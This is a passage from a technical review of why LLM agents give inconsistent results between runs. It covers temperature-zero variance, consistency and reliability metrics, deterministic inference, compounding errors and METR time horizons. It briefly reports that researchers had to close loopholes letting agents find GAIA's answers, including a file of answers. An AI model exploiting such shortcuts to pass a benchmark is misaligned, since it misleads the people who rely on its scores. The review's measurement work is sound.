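The standard deviation was higher at temperature zero than at the recommended temperature for four of the six agents, and no lower for the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that setting the temperature to zero increases variation, but strong evidence that it didn't remove it. Rounding differences on the servers and variation in what the tools return are both likely causes, but the study didn't separate them.

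Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's solve rate, by 11.0 points with nano-agent and 15.2 points with R2E-Gym. The other two models changed by at most 1.6 points. Setting DeepSWE-preview to temperature zero therefore loses a third or more of its successes, and its results still vary between runs.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token after the shared prompt at temperature 1.0, and at the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the median moved from the ninth token to the 32nd. All these positions fall within about the first 1% of a trajectory.

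An early difference isn't necessarily harmful, since two successful runs can also differ from the fifth token on. But Bjarnason and colleagues give an example where the outcomes differed too. They asked Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The reasoning in two runs was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file whose location it had assumed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code" and searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted the method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, while the second solved the task.

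Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the small change in wording. That is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't establish it, because the agent made many more choices in each run before it wrote its patch.

Both scaffolds kept the full history of each run in the prompt. Agents such as Codex replace a long history with a shorter version, which could add variation that this study didn't measure.

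### Same tools, different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which parts of an agent's behavior vary. The study gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending her a message. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 runs in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

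Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs, using two measures. The first, tool sequence similarity, compares the names of the tools each run called, in order. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

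Argument consistency compares the values that the agent passes to each tool. It is the number of values that two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both calls. For example, two emails to the same address with different subjects and messages share one of five distinct values, so they score 0.2.

Consistency averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but filled in the arguments differently. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered argument consistency to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. The final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of cases.

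Only consistency in the choice and order of tools was associated with success. When a model's tool sequences for a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, it completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. The correlation between consistency in arguments and success was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

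That conclusion goes too far. An agent that cancels order 1041 in one run and order 1042 in the next uses the same tools in the same sequence, but the argument determines which purchase the customer loses. The measure gives a low score both to this kind of mistake and to a harmless difference in the wording of an email. Yagubyan's scoring rules also checked only certain key arguments, often against loose patterns, so most differences in the other arguments couldn't count as errors.

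Tool order and success may be associated because hard or vague tasks cause both more variation and more failures. The comparison was also between combinations of model and task, so it doesn't establish that an unusual run of a given agent is more likely to fail than its usual ones. Yagubyan's advice to flag unusual runs depends on that being true.

The study is small, with three or four tasks of each kind, and its models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) are no longer current. Yagubyan found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two tool calls, but even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so there were few later steps at which runs could first differ. The order of actions seems to be less stable on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measured it in a very similar way, with the temperature at zero where possible, and their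 results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores between 0.58 and 0.78.

### Consistency as one part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four properties, including consistency, and measure each one separately. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. GAIA's questions can require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and they used the 165 in its validation set.

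| Property | What the experimenters change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Nothing, over five runs per task | Agreement in success, in the actions and their order, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | The wording of the request, the format of the data, or whether a tool call fails | Accuracy as a share of the accuracy under normal conditions |
| Predictability | Nothing, but the agent rates its confidence after each task | How closely the confidence matches the results |
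| Safety | Nothing, but a language model reviews the trajectory | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this could do |

One test of robustness to tool failures made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%, sometimes only briefly. Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

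The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide disasters that an otherwise well-behaved agent causes 1% of the time.

The metrics still depend partly on accuracy, although they were designed not to. The outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that fails nearly everything also scores high. In the tracker, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80, while an agent that solves 50.3% scores 0.55. The least accurate agent also has a perfect score for robustness to tool failures, since it had few successes to lose.

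Five runs also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. If an agent has exactly a 50% chance on a task, its true score is 0, but its expected score from five runs, which can't split evenly, is 0.2. An earlier version of the metric understated consistency. According to Princeton, a mistake in the formula gave any task with mixed results a score of 0, even if four of five runs had agreed. Scores from the preprint therefore aren't comparable with those in the final paper.

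### Reliability as models improve

Over the two years the study covers, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, whereas an agent that must search the open web to answer a question can fail in many more ways.

Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models already handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some were still much less accurate when a request was reworded, particularly on GAIA. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between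 runs because they can solve a task in more ways, but they didn't test this explanation.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales used to measure them. Many models were already close to the maximum robustness score, so robustness could do little to raise the average. Capability and reliability are still related, since the six most accurate agents in the tracker also have the six highest reliability scores, between 0.84 and 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are too far from perfect accuracy for accuracy alone to be informative.

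Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, build on these four properties and also recommend reporting pass^k. They define reliability as engineers do, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A benchmark score is therefore not enough to support a claim of reliability, which also needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and evidence for the exact configuration in use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to agents, though they don't dispute it. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, which makes failure hard to define, and nobody can list in advance all the requests it will receive.

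### Results for newer models

The most recent models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Before testing them, the researchers closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark and a file containing the answers.

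Smaller tests of other recent agents also found variation. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tested three methods of finding personal information in medical notes, running each five times at temperature zero. The accuracy score of an agent built on Claude Opus had a standard deviation of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.002 for a single pass by Claude Sonnet. The agent's best runs were better than any single pass. Because these two methods used different models, the comparison can't show how much of the extra variation came from the agent's additional steps.

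In *ARIA* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested infotainment systems for faults, running each of six scenarios five times. In 25 of the 30 runs, the result matched the most common one for that scenario. The agent never reached contradictory verdicts on the same scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. An operator can detect and repeat these runs, unlike runs that give a wrong answer.

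*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested two of the strongest current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on working out how a circuit behaves by experimenting with its pins and then rebuilding it. Each agent attempted 18 tasks twice. Without guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed both trials on five tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. Their scores on the same task differed between trials by an average of 15.4 and 16.0 points, respectively. With guidance, GPT-6 Astra passed both trials on seven tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. There were too few tasks and trials to rank the two models, but the results show that large differences between runs persist in current models. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had much smaller gaps, but only because they scored close to zero both times.

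## Would an agent be reliable if every model call were deterministic?

A deterministic server would remove one cause of variation between an agent's runs. It gives the same output for exactly the same input, but the user controls only the agent's first prompt. Every later prompt also contains tool results, which can change between runs even if the model's arithmetic doesn't. If the tool results stay the same too, the agent repeats its first run exactly, including any mistakes.

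### What changes between model calls

Let xᵣ be the prompt at step r of a run. The model M returns an output yᵣ = M(xᵣ), and the agent carries out the tool call in it. The result oᵣ = E(yᵣ, eᵣ) depends on the call and on eᵣ, the state of everything outside the model, such as files, databases and the clock. The next prompt is the old one with the output and the result appended:

xᵣ₊₁ = xᵣ + yᵣ + oᵣ.

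If the model is deterministic, two runs that start from the same prompt match until a tool result differs. After that, the model's inputs differ, so the server's guarantee of identical outputs no longer applies.

Small differences of this kind are common. A tool may print the time at which it ran, or list files in whatever order the disk supplies them. An agent that calls two tools at once may append the results in the order the calls finish. Search results can also change when the documents haven't. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that rebuilding the search engine Elasticsearch's default vector index from the same data changed the results of 3 out of 33 queries. Elasticsearch's keyword ranking also changed after a document was added and then deleted, because the index keeps deleted documents for a while.

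The lamp agent described earlier treats the second order in the list as the duplicate. If the shop's database returns the two orders in no fixed sequence, the agent can cancel 1042 in one run and 1041 in another. The server is deterministic and the model makes the same mistake both times, but the customer gets the right result only when the duplicate happens to be listed second.

The customer is also part of the environment, and benchmarks often use a second language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent's model on a set of retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Real customers probably differ from one another at least as much.

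### Freezing the model, the environment or both

Here, a model is "frozen" if it runs on a deterministic server in a fixed configuration, and an environment is "frozen" if it starts in the same state and returns the same results to the same sequence of calls. If both are frozen, every rerun repeats the first run exactly. If only the model is frozen, two runs match until a tool result differs. Usually neither is frozen, so a difference can start in either the model or the environment.

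Several studies have measured agents without freezing either the model's outputs or the tools' responses. *EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent that sets up software environments. Running on DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero, the agent solved 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks in three trials. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with greedy decoding, 50 times on each of two tasks, one from the Python project Astropy and one from SymPy. The agent got stuck in a loop of repeated tool calls and text in 31 of the SymPy runs and none of the Astropy runs. The longest SymPy run produced 7.67 times as many tokens as the average one. Neither study measured how much of the variation came from the model and how much from the tools.

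Other experiments hold only the environment fixed, which is easy to do with simulated tools like those in Yagubyan's office tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, fixed seeds for all randomness in the environment, and temperature zero for the model. Eight of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation, and the other 25 gave essentially the same result every time. Agents varied most when they had to time their calls around request limits or expiring data.

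Suzuki came closest to holding everything fixed, with a program that assesses whether documents about a medical device meet regulatory requirements. It extracts text from the documents, using optical character recognition for scanned pages, and retrieves the six most relevant passages for each requirement. Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, then writes a verdict with quotations, and the program checks the quotations against the source. Suzuki made every stage deterministic and reran the process with interruptions, with the documents in a different order, on a second machine with the same type of GPU, and on another day. All 776 assessments matched byte for byte each time.

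Turning off batch invariance only for text recognition changed the extracted text of 13 of 42 scanned documents. Moving the whole program to an H100 changed the model's prompt in 126 of the 776 assessments and the verdict in 34. A long chain of steps can therefore be repeatable, but only if its developers control every step that can affect the next one. Suzuki's program isn't an agent, because its steps run in a fixed order that the model can't change. Suzuki also didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct.

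No published experiment appears to have run an agent on a deterministic server with recorded or otherwise fixed tool responses, then let the model and the tools vary one at a time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the agent, its environment and the evaluation software as sources of variation, and marks all three as not quantified. The table shows which combinations the studies above cover.

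| | Environment frozen | Environment not frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **Model frozen** | Suzuki: 776 of 776 assessments identical, but with a fixed sequence of steps | No experiment on agents found |
| **Model not frozen** | Yagubyan: tool sequences 0.87 similar; *ContractBench*: variation mostly in 8 of 33 tasks | *EnvPilot*: 78 to 87 of 112 tasks solved; Pan and colleagues: 31 of 50 runs stuck on one task |

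The studies use different models and tasks, so subtracting one result from another wouldn't show how much each source of variation contributes. The contributions also may not be additive, because the sources can interact. For example, a rounding difference can lead an agent to open a web page it would otherwise have ignored, and that page may have changed since the last run.

### A hundred tasks

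A made-up example shows what freezing does to an agent's scores. Of 100 tasks, the agent always succeeds on 40, never succeeds on 20, and succeeds half the time on the other 40. With fresh runs, its pass@1 is 60%, because it solves the 40 certain tasks and an average of 20 uncertain ones. The chance of solving an uncertain task five times in a row is 1 in 32, so pass^5 is

(40 + 40 × 1/32) / 100 = 41.25%.

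The chance of failing five times in a row is also 1 in 32, so pass@5 is 78.75%.

If the model and the environment were both deterministic, each of the 40 uncertain tasks would have the same result in every run. All three scores would then equal the share of tasks solved in the first run.

| | Fresh runs | Everything frozen |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% on average |
| pass^5 | 41.25% | 60% on average |
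| pass@5 | 78.75% | 60% on average |
| Outcome consistency, average of (2p − 1)² | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The agent now looks much more reliable by pass^5 and consistency, but it is no better at the tasks. The frozen score also depends on luck. The number of uncertain tasks solved has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the score will usually be between 54% and 66%. Repeating the frozen test always gives the same score, so repetition can't show that a different configuration might have scored five points higher or lower.

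The gain in pass^5 holds when the same input recurs exactly, as it might in a nightly job that processes unchanged files. But customers rarely phrase a request exactly the same way twice, and rewording it can change which of the 40 uncertain tasks succeed. If the new results are independent of the old ones, about ten tasks that used to succeed will fail and about ten that used to fail will succeed, so the total will stay close to 60.

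The example simplifies in two ways. A slight rewording may leave the outcomes of many uncertain tasks unchanged. Making an agent deterministic with greedy decoding also differs from keeping one random sample, because greedy decoding can be systematically better or worse than sampling, and was much worse for DeepSWE-preview.

### Rewording the request

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested how two agents respond to changes that shouldn't affect the answer. The agents were GPT-5-mini running in Codex and Kimi-K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, running in the OpenHands scaffold. The tasks came from a set of 64 data-transformation problems, a set of 500 function calls, and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text. They then calculated how often two versions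 of the same task both succeeded or both failed.

With these wording changes, agreement was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. Ordinary variation between runs could produce similar figures, so they don't by themselves show that rewording often changes the result. The agent in the 100-task example would score 0.80 without any rewording, because two fresh runs always agree on 60 tasks and agree half the time on the other 40. With a frozen model and environment, any change in the outcome would come from the new wording. Determinism would make this kind of experiment more informative, but it wouldn't make the agents less sensitive to wording.

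Changes to the form of a task had much larger effects. When the Kimi-K2 agent had to fetch the description of a software problem from a simulated issue tracker instead of finding it in the prompt, its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified dropped to 25%, with a wide margin of error. When it had to write function calls in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data, its accuracy fell to 0.1%. It produced mismatched tags and left out brackets, although the same calls succeeded in JSON. An operator who had tested this agent only on JSON would not have discovered the problem, however many times they reran the tests on a deterministic server.

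Raj and colleagues also paraphrased the instructions for a sample of 50 tasks several times in succession. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of successive paraphrases rose from three to ten. The researchers acknowledge that repeated paraphrasing may change what the instructions ask for, so the decline may not be entirely due to the agent.

### Recursive Semantic Divergence

Comparing only final outcomes doesn't show where two runs begin to disagree or how much they disagree afterwards. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure for this. It takes two independent runs from the same state s, meaning the same conversation so far, and compares their actions step by step. A language model scores each pair of actions as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 if the relation is unclear.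 With dₜ as the score at step t, the divergence is the average over possible pairs of runs of

d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …,

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Abichandani and colleagues use 0.8, so the largest possible value is 5. The measure is called recursive because the divergence at one step equals the immediate disagreement plus γ times the divergence from the next step on.

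A low divergence U limits how much an agent can vary. If U is below 0.25, the probability that the agent's next action comes from a single set of equivalent actions is at least 1 − 2U. At U = 0.1, for example, the agent does essentially the same thing next at least 80% of the time.

A high divergence doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Abichandani and colleagues give the example of one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. Both end with the same confirmation. The measure compares the runs step by step, so it counts contradictions at the first two steps and agreement at the third, for a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, even though the traveler gets the same trip. A fully frozen agent has a divergence of zero whether it books the right trip or the wrong one.

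Computing the measure exactly would require very many runs, so the researchers trained a small neural network to predict it from the conversation so far. They then used reinforcement learning to reward agents for low predicted divergence. They tested four small Qwen models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on airline customer service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on ToolSandbox, which includes calendar and web search tasks. For the two older models, each test consisted of eight tasks, each run eight times at temperature zero.

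Their main measure of variation was the standard deviation of a progress score divided by its average. It fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, with the largest drop, from 0.90 to 0.44, for the 3-billion-parameter model on ToolSandbox. Part of that drop comes from dividing by a larger number, since the model's average progress rose from 0.271 to 0.340. In the eighth combination, the 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the measure rose by 14%. The researchers point to one task on which training had made failure more frequent, reducing average progress from 0.375 to 0.125.

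For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also measured divergence directly on new runs.

| Benchmark | Divergence before training | After training | Successful runs before (of 64) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 0.672 | 0.317 | 19 | 16 |
| τ²-bench | 0.873 | 0.875 | 7 | 8 |

Training to reduce divergence cut it by more than half on ToolSandbox, but the agent didn't succeed more often. On τ²-bench, the training didn't change divergence. With only eight tasks per benchmark, the small differences in success could easily be due to chance. None of the average divergences was below 0.25, so the guarantee that applies below that level doesn't cover them.

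An agent that gave the same useless reply to every request would receive the highest possible reward. Abichandani and colleagues think their agents avoided this because training started from models that could already make some progress. They suggest weaker models would probably need a reward for correctness as well. Their experiments also don't show why runs at temperature zero still differed, because the researchers didn't freeze the server or the environment separately.

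### Is determinism a precondition for engineering?

Engineers who want deterministic servers usually argue that they can't improve a system if its results change for no visible reason. In a test by Xin and colleagues, changing only the load on an ordinary SGLang server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems. So if a developer edits a prompt and 30 answers change, the edit may not be the cause. Hosted models have the same problem. Suzuki sent 70 fixed prompts five times in one day to each of 14 commercial deployments, using the most deterministic settings each accepted. Ten of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts and cited different passages on 23.

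With a frozen system, the developer knows that the edit caused every change, but not whether the edit was an improvement. When Suzuki moved the medical program to another type of GPU, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the prompts were identical. The new GPU caused those changes, but they aren't evidence that the program became better or worse at interpreting medical regulations. Likewise, a harmless edit could flip the results of about 20 tasks in the 100-task example. The developer would still need many tasks, several seeds or several wordings to find out whether the agent's success rate had improved.

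Determinism is therefore necessary to trace an individual change with certainty, but not to measure average performance. Suzuki accepts that statistical consistency is enough for averages, but argues for exact repetition when each verdict becomes part of a record that someone may later have to check.

Shah (2025), a consultant, considers determinism valuable for narrow tests with fixed prompts in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLMs?*, but not for open-ended agent work, where he attributes most failures to poor planning and generalization. He describes an agent that, given the same prompt each time, loops endlessly in one run, gives a shallow answer in the next and succeeds in a third. Poor planning alone can't explain why those runs differ, because a deterministic agent in an unchanging environment would make the same plan each time. It can explain why so many of the possible runs go badly,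 which determinism would not change.

### Checking results and trying again

Software engineer Steven Sklar argues in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) that the result of a programming task has to be exact, but the route to it doesn't. Two programmers can write very different code that does the same job. For operations that must work the same way every time, he recommends having agents write tested tools and call them instead of improvising.

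This works well if the check is good and the agent can retry without doing harm. A coding agent can discard a patch that fails its tests, but a support agent can't simply start over after refunding the wrong customer. The support agent has to check before acting or try the action on a copy of the database first.

Variation helps because a retry may succeed where the first attempt failed. Suppose the agent in the 100-task example tries each task until a check accepts the result, up to five times. With a perfect check, it delivers 78.75 correct results on average and reports failure on the rest. A fully deterministic agent delivers 60 correct results, because every retry repeats the first attempt.

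Retries also give wrong results more chances to pass an imperfect check. Suppose the check accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones. The expected outcomes for 100 tasks are as follows.

| | Correct results | Wrong results accepted | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| Up to five attempts | 75.7 | 11.8 | 12.5 |

Retries add about 16 correct results but almost triple the number of wrong results that pass the check. About eight of the 12 wrong results come from the 20 tasks that the agent can never do. How many retries are worth allowing therefore depends on how good the check is and how much damage an undetected mistake would cause.

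### Voting, and the case for variation

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic inference is harmful. They report that a single deterministic run per question hides abilities and weaknesses that show up over many samples. They also report that methods that compare several lines of reasoning become much less accurate without variation, and that one run can miss rare but dangerous answers. Their best-known example of useful variation is self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and the program takes the most common answer. Earlier research found that this greatly improved results on grade-school math problems.

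Voting over whole answers helps only if the right answer is common enough. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independent. A majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time if the model is right 70% of the time, but only 16% of the time if the model is right 30% of the time. At exactly 50%, voting makes no difference, so it wouldn't raise the expected score in the 100-task example if every wrong attempt gave the same wrong answer. When the wrong answers differ from each other, the right one can win with less than half the votes. But if the model misreads a problem the same way each time, as GPT-5 seems to have done on some of the bugs in Mehta's test, voting would pick the wrong answer.

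The objections that Joshi and colleagues raise apply to running a model once with greedy decoding, not to deterministic servers in general. A deterministic server can still sample using different seeds. Five seeds give five different attempts, which a program can check, retry or put to a vote, and anyone with the same configuration can reproduce each attempt later. Varying the seed also helps find rare dangerous answers. If such an answer occurs in 1% of samples, 100 runs with different seeds have a 63% chance of finding it, while 100 runs with the same seed provide no more information than one.

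## Why do early errors grow over a long task?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most of its long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong, even if the mistakes are unrelated. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because it stays in the agent's context or changes the files and databases it works on. Such a mistake is called a cascading error. Suppose the support agent in the lamp example wrongly writes in its notes that order 1041 is the duplicate. Relying on that note, it then makes further mistakes by cancelling 1041, refunding it and telling the customer that 1042 is on its way.

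### The arithmetic of compounding

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue for optimism about agents, though people often cite it as a reason for pessimism. The last column equals ln(0.5)/ln(p), the number of steps at which an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes that number about ten times larger.

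The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally hard and that the agent never recovers. The assumption about recovery matters most. If an agent with a 1% error rate notices and repairs nine of every ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Differences in difficulty between steps have less effect on the overall success rate. An agent that never fails on 90 easy steps and succeeds 90% of the time on each of 10 hard ones also averages 99% per step, and it completes the task 35% of the time. But all its failures occur at the hard steps, so a developer would know where to add checks.

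### A constant failure rate

METR, a research organization, measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

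Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, a 50% chance of completing Monday's work means a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given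 the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering.

The prediction was much less accurate for a later model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes from this, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

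By then Ord was ready to give up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he endorses a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate falls during a task if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. But a κ of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, which is still well above 0.09. Ord had expected a lower κ for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when the estimate came out close to those for other models. He suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

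### Hard tasks and easy tasks

A ratio below 0.32 doesn't show that the failure rate falls within a task, because the tasks may simply differ in difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 24 minutes on one-third of tasks and 12 hours on the rest, whatever their length. Its overall success rate, with t in minutes, is

⅓ × 2^(−t/24) + ⅔ × 2^(−t/720).

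The overall success rate falls to 80% at about 27 minutes and to 50% at just under 5 hours, almost exactly METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, while the easy ones keep the overall rate above 50% for hours. The example's numbers are made up, but they show that a constant failure rate within every task can produce the observed ratio between the two times.

METR's method also affects how much the ratio can reveal. METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It fits one curve to the results of all the tasks,

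S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

and reads both horizons from it. Their ratio is always 4^(−1/β), so it only restates the steepness of the curve. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a β of 1, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 to a β of about 0.58. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that any such curve with β at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. It could equally come from tasks on which the failure rate rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, however precise the curve became.

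Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without a failure. This is true for any mixture of hard and easy tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. Completing the one-hour task twice is more likely if the failure rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

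Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original data, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising rate. A simpler comparison also suggests a rising rate. If rates were constant, requiring four successes in four runs would make the 50% horizon four times shorter, but according to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that it became only about 2.3 times shorter on average.

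Runs started together might fail for a shared reason, such as a server fault, which would look like a rising rate. Zhao therefore also compared only runs started at different times, and the result for the five models held. In METR's newer data, it held for only three of the five strong models that could be tested this way. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed with actual people, it held for none of ten. If the effect is real, errors may build up within a task, or longer tasks may be harder for agents out of proportion to the time humans need. Telling these explanations apart requires observing the same task at several lengths.

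### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested only whether a model could carry out a plan it was given, using a task so simple that its difficulty barely changes from step to step. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words served as the plan.

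Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its sequences. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have done so in 86% of them, so its accuracy must have fallen as the sequence went on.

Models may get worse over a long task because their context grows longer, or because they imitate the errors in it. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

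Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone must reduce it. Each increase in the share of errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text. If the text is full of errors, that continuation contains more errors. Length affected larger models much less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too got worse as the experimenters added errors.

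Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can avoid self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the problem instead of continuing the text. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. In ordinary models, deleting old turns from the context reduced self-conditioning too, but asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate it.

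It is unclear how much this protects an agent. Ignoring earlier answers works in the adding task because all the words are still in the conversation, so a model can work out the total again. An agent that has deleted a file can't undo the deletion by reasoning afresh, and its next tool calls will return accurate results from a damaged project. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, including GAIA, but the result for reasoning models comes from one family of models on the adding task.

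### Drifting off the usual path

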